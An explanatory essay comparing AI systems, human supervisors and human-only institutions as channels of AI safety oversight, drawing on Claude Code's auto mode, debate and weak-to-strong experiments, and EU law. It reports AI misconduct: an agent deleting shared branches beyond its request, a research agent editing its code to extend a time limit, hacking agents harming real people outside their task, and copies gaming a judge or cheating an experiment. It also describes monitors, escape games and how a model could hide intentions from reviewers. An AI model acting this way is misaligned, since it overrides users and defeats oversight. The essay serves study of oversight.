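# Should AI safety oversight run through other AI systems, human supervisors or human-only institutions?

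## The three channels and how to compare them

AI safety oversight means checking what AI systems do, stopping them before or while they cause harm, and holding someone accountable for the result. Proposals differ on who should do most of this work. Some assign it to other AI systems, some to people who supervise AI, and some to institutions, such as regulators and courts, in which only people make decisions.

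The dispute has sharpened as AI agents have spread. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals by acting, whereas earlier systems mostly answered questions or asked permission at each step. A user gives an agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into steps and carries them out with software tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions agents that browse the web, write and run programs, and work with other agents.

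An incident with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows why the choice of channel matters. Programmers keep parallel versions of their work, called branches, some on their own machines and some on a server their team shares. A user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts the incident from the company's internal incident log.

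### Who makes the binding decision

With Anthropic's "auto mode" switched on, a second AI model checks the command before it runs and blocks it, because the request was vague and the deletion destructive. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue. The user is interrupted only if the second model blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The software then stops the agent and passes the matter to a person, which is called escalation. An AI-AI channel is an arrangement in which one AI system checks another and can block, flag or correct it without a person deciding the case.

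By default, though, Claude Code shows the user the command and waits for approval. This is a human-AI channel, in which a person supervises the AI system and can overrule or stop it. It is still a human-AI channel if the person uses AI tools to supervise.

In the human-only channel, people decide through an institution such as a board, regulator, court or treaty body, and no AI system makes any of the decisions. Suppose the company's board had banned agents from deleting anything on the shared server before the user typed the command, and its engineers had withheld that permission from every agent's account. The command would have failed without anyone reviewing that particular deletion. A law could impose the same ban on a whole industry.

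The channels differ in who makes the binding decision, the one that settles whether an action goes ahead. The server that rejects the command only applies the board's decision. A looser rule has to be interpreted in each case. Under Anthropic's default rules, for example, the AI model must block irreversible losses that the user did not authorise, so it has to judge whether "clean up old branches" amounts to authorisation. People wrote that rule, but the AI model settles the case, so the case runs through the AI-AI channel.

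A human-only channel can still use AI to gather information. For example, officials at a regulator deciding whether a company may release a new model cannot read every test log, so they base their decision on an AI system's summary. The channel is still human-only because the officials can question the summary, demand the logs and refuse the release. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) allows for such help by defining human oversight as a deliberate human activity that "may be technologically supported".

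The summary can still mislead the officials. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, distinguishes reviews in which people see the AI system's full analysis before starting their own from reviews in which people work independently and the AI system then adds what they missed. In both, the final list of hazards combines what the people and the AI system found. But officials who start from the summary have read nothing else, so they have to notice for themselves any hazard it omits. This weakens the regulator's judgment, but the officials still make the decision and answer for it.

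A person who approves whatever an AI system recommends presents the opposite problem. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes a "veneer" of human oversight over an essentially automated process that was not built to respect the person's judgement. If the approver lacks the time, knowledge or authority to refuse, the recommendation is the binding decision and the arrangement is automation. If the approver could refuse but never does, the arrangement still belongs to the human-AI channel, but it works badly. An approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, but a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of them if nearly all the commands were harmless.

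The regulator can turn the company down, while the approver may be unable to reject anything. Sorting by source of information would still put them in the same class, because both read what an AI system wrote.

### The jobs that make up oversight

Researchers disagree about what oversight should include, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that they agree it includes finding and fixing mistakes. In older work on automation, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the outcome. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Neither list includes penalties, which an overseer needs to change the behaviour of a company as well as a machine. Combining the lists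 and adding penalties gives six jobs.

| Job | In the case of the branches |
|---|---|
| Setting rules | Deciding beforehand which deletions an agent may make |
| Watching | Following the agent's commands as it works |
| Judging | Deciding whether this deletion exceeds what the user asked for |
| Stopping | Refusing the command or halting the agent |
| Investigating | Finding out afterwards what the team lost and why |
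| Imposing consequences | Making whoever is at fault pay, repair the damage or lose a permission |

The balance among these jobs shifts as agents do more on their own. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would save her little work, but if she only checks the general pattern occasionally, she won't catch a breach of confidence until after it has happened. They propose moving much of the supervision to before the agent acts, when she sets rules and says which cases must come back to her, and to afterward, when she inspects the record and revises the rules.

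One deployment can therefore use several channels at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Probes read a model's internal computations, a second model reviews the first model's actions, further AI layers do much of the investigating, and then people respond. The European Union's AI Act combines channels differently. Through Article 14, a legislature, which is a human-only institution, requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems.

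An institution can also do several of the jobs itself. AISI had to do so after agents it was testing for hacking ability took sustained action against real people outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute reported the incident, paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of the work.

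Assigning oversight jobs does not guarantee that anyone has the means to do them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and that almost all of it now falls on users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It asks developers to build in points where an agent must pause for a human decision, and deployers to choose how closely to supervise based on how risky an action is and how easily it can be reversed.

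### What an overseer can see

An agent's overseer works mainly from the transcript of a session, which contains the user's messages, the agent's own text, the commands it sent to its tools and the results. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. In the case of the branches, the commands show that the agent was about to delete work on the server. The chain of thought might show whether the agent overlooked the ambiguity in the request or noticed it and went ahead.

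AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one advanced AI agent now typically monitors another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) explains that these monitors may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. A monitor that reads only actions can miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look innocent.

The chain of thought has limits as evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour escapes notice and that the method may be fragile. Experts whom AISI interviewed disagreed about whether future models will reason in internal states that produce no readable text. Taylor and colleagues tested new models and found that many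 of the properties monitoring relies on were already weakening. These limits affect every channel, because a regulator investigating an incident needs a readable record as much as an AI monitor does.

### Oversight and control

Legal writers often include the power to intervene in their definition of oversight. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for instance, treats oversight as meaningful only if people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. Manheim and Homewood would call that control. In their scheme, control operates before or during an action and aims to prevent failure, for example by withholding permission, requiring approval or providing an emergency stop. Oversight operates after the action or at the level of policy. It uses tools such as audits, appeals, liability and accident reports to detect failures, repair damage or give a company reason to avoid the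 next failure. Oversight meant to prevent harm still depends on control, because detecting a problem does not prevent harm unless someone can stop the system.

The border depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with human inspectors at the end. A manager can describe the inspectors as a separate body that oversees the line, or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. The AI model that refuses to delete the branches can also be described either way.

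The wider usage is more convenient for comparing channels, and the six jobs follow it. Stopping is direct control, while investigating and imposing consequences are oversight in the narrow sense. The distinction is still useful because control and narrow oversight have different requirements. A car's fuel injector runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can control it entirely through limits fixed in advance because they know the system and can specify every situation that matters. Nobody can specify every such situation for an agent with open access to the internet, so some of its failures will get past the controls and someone will have to find them later.

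### Reliability, speed and accountability

Reliability has two measures, because an overseer can err in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the overseer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer that approves everything has a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

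Anthropic published both error rates for its AI approver. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. In a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 6.6% of the dangerous commands. A slower second check of the commands the first had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

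How often harmful actions occur also matters. If one command in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 commands include 100 harmful ones. At the final rates, the approver would stop 83 of these and let 17 through. It would also block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless commands. About five in six blocks would therefore be false alarms, even with a false-alarm rate below half a percent, and a person reviewing the blocked commands would spend most of the day on harmless ones.

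Speed is the time from a harmful act to its being stopped. When a check runs before the action and succeeds, that time is zero. When the check fails, the interval lasts until another overseer notices, so a fair measure has to include the failures. A prohibition adopted in advance is equally quick against the harms its drafters foresaw, but institutions are slow when a new kind of harm appears and someone has to write a new rule. Delay is more tolerable when someone can undo the damage. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks catch some fraud only after the money has moved, and then reverse the transaction. A team can restore a deleted branch if a colleague still has a copy. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that some actions may be impossible to roll back.

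Accountability is harder to quantify, but Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) offers a test. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or superior. The forum can question the actor and judge its account, and the actor may face consequences. These range from a fine to a minister's resignation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure.

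Some scholars define accountability as any duty to report and justify, whether or not consequences are possible. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because this separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He also does not accept transparency as a substitute, because an organisation can publish information without any particular forum scrutinising it. Anthropic's publication of its approver's 17% miss rate is transparency, and would become accountability if a particular body could summon the company, question it about the figure and impose consequences based on its answer.

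An AI model that lets a deletion through is not a person or an organisation, so it cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense. If the branches had been deleted, the test would have been whether the user, the employer or Anthropic had to explain the loss to someone with the power to impose consequences for a bad explanation.

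## The case for AI systems overseeing AI

An AI overseer cannot be held accountable for its mistakes, but supporters of AI oversight argue that only AI can keep up with the work. Their first reason is its volume. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that "the volume of produced code quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". By October 2025, the AI code reviewer they built at OpenAI was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes from outside the company each day.

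Investigators face the same problem after an incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than thirty years of full-time work. METR gave most of the reading to AI systems, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson call it "inescapable" that some models will have to oversee others.

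Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells AI governance products, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that human review is too slow to stop fast-moving failures. He points to flash crashes in financial markets, which spread before anyone realises something is wrong. "At best," he writes of human review, "it explains them after the damage is done." His examples are mostly systems that make millions of decisions an hour. A programming agent works slowly enough for its user to approve a single command, but the user may not be there. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning.

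Supporters add that an AI overseer does not tire. When Anthropic compared auto mode with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session ran. Developers can also make as many copies of an overseer as they need and improve them all at once. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic cases of misbehaviour. Anthropic then gave the reviewing model more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's cases fell from 12% to 7%. Copying an overseer also copies its weaknesses, which matters if overseers make correlated errors.

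### AI feedback in place of human feedback

AI systems began judging other AI systems during training, before anyone used them to approve an agent's commands. In the older method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, has an AI model do much of the comparing, based on written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits the method with showing that such principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

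The weakness of AI feedback is that training rewards any answer the AI judge accepts, even when the judge is wrong. A model that learns to exploit the judge's mistakes is "reward hacking". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not see the researchers' answer key. As training continued, the judge approved more answers but fewer were correct, and a developer without the key would have seen only the rise in approvals.

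### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a possible remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument that the judge might have missed. Debate is a human-AI channel if the judge is a person and an AI-AI channel if the judge is a weaker AI model.

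Kenton and colleagues tested the AI-AI version by adding a critic to their experiment. One copy of the model solved a problem, another copy criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than it had without a critic. The solver peaked at 74.7% correct answers, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it directly on the answer key. Adding the critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points lost by relying on an AI judge, or about 45%.

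The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They expect debate training to end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start from a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each question, and human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not rise when a single AI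 adviser argued for one answer.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. These two models already got most of the answers right, so they had less room to improve than the people did. Still, in most of the other settings tested, AI judges made no gain comparable to the human one. This is a problem for the AI-AI channel because it suggests that debate works best with human judges, whose time is scarcest.

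Debate also remains largely a research method. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Drexler's many competing systems

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get trustworthy answers from very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Several systems would propose answers, and a varied set of AI critics, rather than a single judge, would look for faults. A deception would fail if even one critic exposed it.

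Drexler listed the conditions that make such silence hard to arrange. There should be many systems, with different histories and opposed objectives. They should have few ways to communicate, know little about one another's circumstances, and make one-off decisions so that they cannot build up cooperation over time. In 2025 he reprinted the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which describes a scheme where AI systems propose, criticise, carry out and monitor plans but people choose among them.

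Recent experiments support Drexler's emphasis on variety, though none of them tested his full design. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude to work on the same research problem. Without guidance, the copies soon converged on a few similar ideas. Giving each copy a different starting direction, even a vague one, kept their work varied and produced better results. Adding copies therefore does not by itself supply the diversity Drexler wants, but a developer can create some of it with little effort.

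Carro and colleagues found something similar when AI judges deliberated in panels. On panels of the same model, a minority with the right answer adopted the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. But no panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges as a group. These judges were also making honest mistakes, whereas Drexler's design has to withstand systems that collude.

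### Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

A company that uses its current model to oversee the next one needs a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the odds change as the gap between them grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

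p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two players' scores in that game. With equal scores the chance is one half. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is one in eleven.

A model's score in a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the same gap in general ability can be harmless in one game and severe in another. The researchers also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps between models make each check more likely to succeed, but all of them have to succeed. Three checks with an 80% chance of success each have only a 51% chance of all succeeding.

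For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for this kind of oversight:

| Game | Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

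The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate did best partly because greater capability improved judges' judging but not debaters' ability to mislead them. The games are rough stand-ins for real oversight because the planted flaws were simpler than real ones and the escapes were role-play. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a chain of AI overseers can safely bridge a large gap in ability.

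Other researchers ask whether a weak model can *train* a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes. Researchers score the result from 0, if the strong model does no better than the weak one, to 1, if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the early evidence, from 2023, as positive, but not for all tasks.

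Wen and colleagues used this problem for their nine copies of Claude. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also describes attempts to cheat. One copy noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

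*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) offers one reason why results vary so much. It found that success depends largely on what a model has learned before training with weak supervision, and especially on whether its written reasoning supports its answers. A weak overseer may therefore do well with one strong model and fail with another of similar ability.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

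The AI overseers now in everyday use are simpler than debates or chains. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, relied at first on one reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each command goes through these steps:

1. The software allows low-risk actions without review. The agent may read and search files, for example, and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can inspect the changes later.
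2. A fast filter examines everything else. The reviewing model answers only yes or no to blocking the command, under instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the command, the model looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. If the model still objects, the software refuses the command and gives the agent the reason.
5. Once refusals reach the limit of three in a row or twenty in a session, the software turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

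The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic also removes tool results, since a web page or file can contain an attacker's hidden instructions. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

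This is close to the restricted communication that Drexler recommends, but the agent and reviewer are both Claude models, so they lack the variety he also wants. A drawback of the restriction is that if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented it. However, the reviewer performed worse when Anthropic showed it everything. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

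The two-stage design also explains why, in Anthropic's March 2026 figures, the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses to 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach. The slower check reviews only commands that the fast filter has flagged. It can release those commands but can't catch any that the filter missed, so each release either removes a false alarm or adds a miss. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the miss rate likewise rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

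Anthropic accepts the extra misses because people switch off an overseer that interrupts them too often. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. An overseer that misses 17% of overreach is a large improvement for those users. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and describes it as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

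OpenAI uses a similar system for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. A second AI agent reviews the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route in four of those cases and asks the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. In a test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Its designers warn that it offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

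Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By then it had added categories of action that the reviewing model should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The reviewing model also now sees whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

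### Who oversees the overseer?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the overseer also needs oversight. If a company cannot trust an agent, it is unclear why it should trust a reviewer built in much the same way. A third model could check the reviewer, but then someone would have to check the third model. Ending the chain with a person who reads everything brings back the problem of volume, while ending it with an AI system means relying on a judgement that nobody has checked.

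In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff warned that their AI analysts might have made errors nobody caught, and that one of the models often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was investigating. They also said their method would not have worked if the analysts had been deceptive.

Kazim compares the objection to the complaint that police should not govern themselves. He says the comparison fails if the overseer is independent, follows rules set by people, and leaves a record they can inspect. With those safeguards, people can test an overseer on a sample of cases, as Anthropic did with its 52, without reading every decision. A sample can show how often the overseer fails on familiar problems, but it is much less useful for detecting a new kind of failure or an overseer that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

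A more ambitious reply is that checking can be easier than doing. Writing a correct program may require a long search among designs, but a single input that makes it fail proves it wrong. If checking is easier, a weaker overseer, or one that uses less computation, can supervise a stronger agent, and people can more easily verify the overseer's findings. OpenAI's work on code review provides some support. Its reviewer used a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code and found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. But when the researchers cut the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on code written by AI than on code written by people. The advantage may therefore be smaller for the work that AI overseers have to check.

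In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weak AI judges whether solutions by stronger models were correct, with and without a critic as strong as the solver. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, both on programming problems, the critic made no measurable difference and was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less often after hearing from a critic, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony.

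Whether a pairing benefited depended on whether the critic checked better than the judge and whether the judge then tested the critic's claims, not on how much better the critic was at checking than at solving. This result is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it weakens the reply to the regress. Even if checking is easier than doing, an extra AI checker adds little unless it can detect something the existing checker cannot and get that checker to verify it.

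Auto mode's misses show another limit. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a command as dangerous but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. A user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, without intending to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects. The request to "clean up old branches" raises the same problem. Testing the command can't show whether the user meant the shared branches, and the reviewer has no more evidence about this than the agent does. Asking the user would settle it, but would cause the interruption that auto mode is meant to avoid.

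## The case for people supervising AI

Instructions leave out much of their purpose and context. The case for human supervision starts from the fact that the person who gave the instruction can supply both. For example, a user who asks an AI to "clean up old branches" can explain which branches they mean and why they want this done.

Software developers run into this gap in their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 regular users of programming agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The users reported that agents overlook requirements an experienced programmer takes for granted, such as security and ease of maintenance. One described asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent just adds T to the route, whereas a good programmer would realise that a break takes time and let the traveller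 choose how long it lasts.

An agent can also understand an instruction perfectly and still do something unacceptable. Gaube and colleagues therefore include judging justice and fairness, as well as spotting errors, among an overseer's duties. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must protect either its passengers or pedestrians in a crash. People from different cultures disagree about the right choice, and Liu and Xu argue that society, rather than the car or its programmers, has to settle it.

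That argument is partly about values and partly about standing. Even an AI system with admirable values would have no authority to decide for other people. But being human does not confer that authority either. A programmer who approves an AI agent's request to delete a colleague's branches may have no more right to delete them than the agent had. The argument from standing therefore supports supervision by someone with authority over the matter, who may not be the person using the agent.

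Supporters also expect people to make different mistakes from machines. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a researcher called Ryo who tests AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. In one task, an agent analyses video of walking fruit flies, and Ryo plots the positions of a left leg and a right leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, Ryo can tell that something went wrong earlier in the analysis without reading any of the agent's code. A person like Ryo can be useful without being more accurate than an AI reviewer if he catches some of what it misses, though experiments on how much people catch give mixed results.

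### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* has to approve or contribute to a decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can step in. A person *over the loop* sets the limits of the system's use, reviews its overall results and can change or withdraw the system, but doesn't follow individual decisions. Writers use the last two terms loosely.

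People can supervise an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, one of the examples in Gaube and colleagues, in all three ways. A radiologist in the loop examines each scan and confirms or rejects the tool's finding before anyone treats the patient. A senior radiologist on the loop watches the tool sort the queue of patients automatically and corrects its priorities. A hospital committee over the loop studies the results and limits the tool to the patient groups for whom it works well.

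The first arrangement requires expert time on every case, so the supervisors' workload grows as fast as the AI system's. It can also lead to approval fatigue. The second saves time but requires someone to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do badly. When something does happen, that person must quickly understand a situation they had no part in creating. The third takes the least effort per decision. It can reveal problems that no single scan would show, such as a slow decline in accuracy, but by then the patients whose scans revealed the problem have already been misdiagnosed.

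A hospital can combine several kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers: one for individual outputs as they appear, one for the system's performance over time, and one for compliance with laws and contracts. A radiologist who corrects a report can also pass the error to the second layer, where developers may find a pattern and retrain the tool.

### Meaningful human control

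A person can be in the loop without controlling anything, for instance by approving targets faster than anyone could assess them. The debate about autonomous weapons produced a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons.

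In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understood what it could do and could have acted on that understanding. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons.

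Suppose the user wanted to tidy only their own machine, but the agent deletes the team's branches. The agent fails the tracking condition because the user's reason for the request did not support that deletion. If the user approved the command without realising it would affect the shared server, the user does not satisfy the tracing condition either, although an engineer who knowingly gave the agent that permission might.

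Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A car's fuel injector meets both with nobody watching it, because engineers understood it and built it to serve the driver's purposes. A person over the loop can therefore have meaningful control, and being in the loop doesn't guarantee it.

The conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for helping an engineer decide what to build. They don't specify whose reasons count when people disagree, or how much the responsible person must have understood. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no universally accepted definition and no place in international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective.

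### What European law requires

The European Union legally requires human supervision of AI, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a system can fall into this class because it is a product that EU law already regulates, because it helps keep such a product safe, or because its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

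The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Developers must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Under *Article 26* in the same Commission edition, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

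Most of this is compatible with a person on the loop. Article 14 requires people in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 2 August 2026 as the original starting date for the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs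 change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Critics doubt that Article 14 will achieve much when it does apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that by concentrating on developers, the Act neglects how design and working context cause automation bias. A radiologist who knows about the bias may still give in to it with only two minutes per scan. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that agents are not necessarily high-risk, so many may fall outside Article 14. It also finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

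### What AI companies tell their models

A stop button also works only if the system doesn't bypass it. Passi and Singh cite a test by the company Sakana AI of an agent that automates scientific research. The testers had set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

AI companies try to prevent such behaviour partly by writing down how their models should treat human authority and training the models accordingly. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result in a particular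 case. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of the social good, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone, so the argument from standing applies to the company as well as to its models.

OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest evidence of what people want, but models should use judgement where instructions don't settle what to do. The vague request about the branches is such a case.

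In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development, generally ahead of its wider ethical judgement. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without realising it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. Claude may object, or decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it must not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown.

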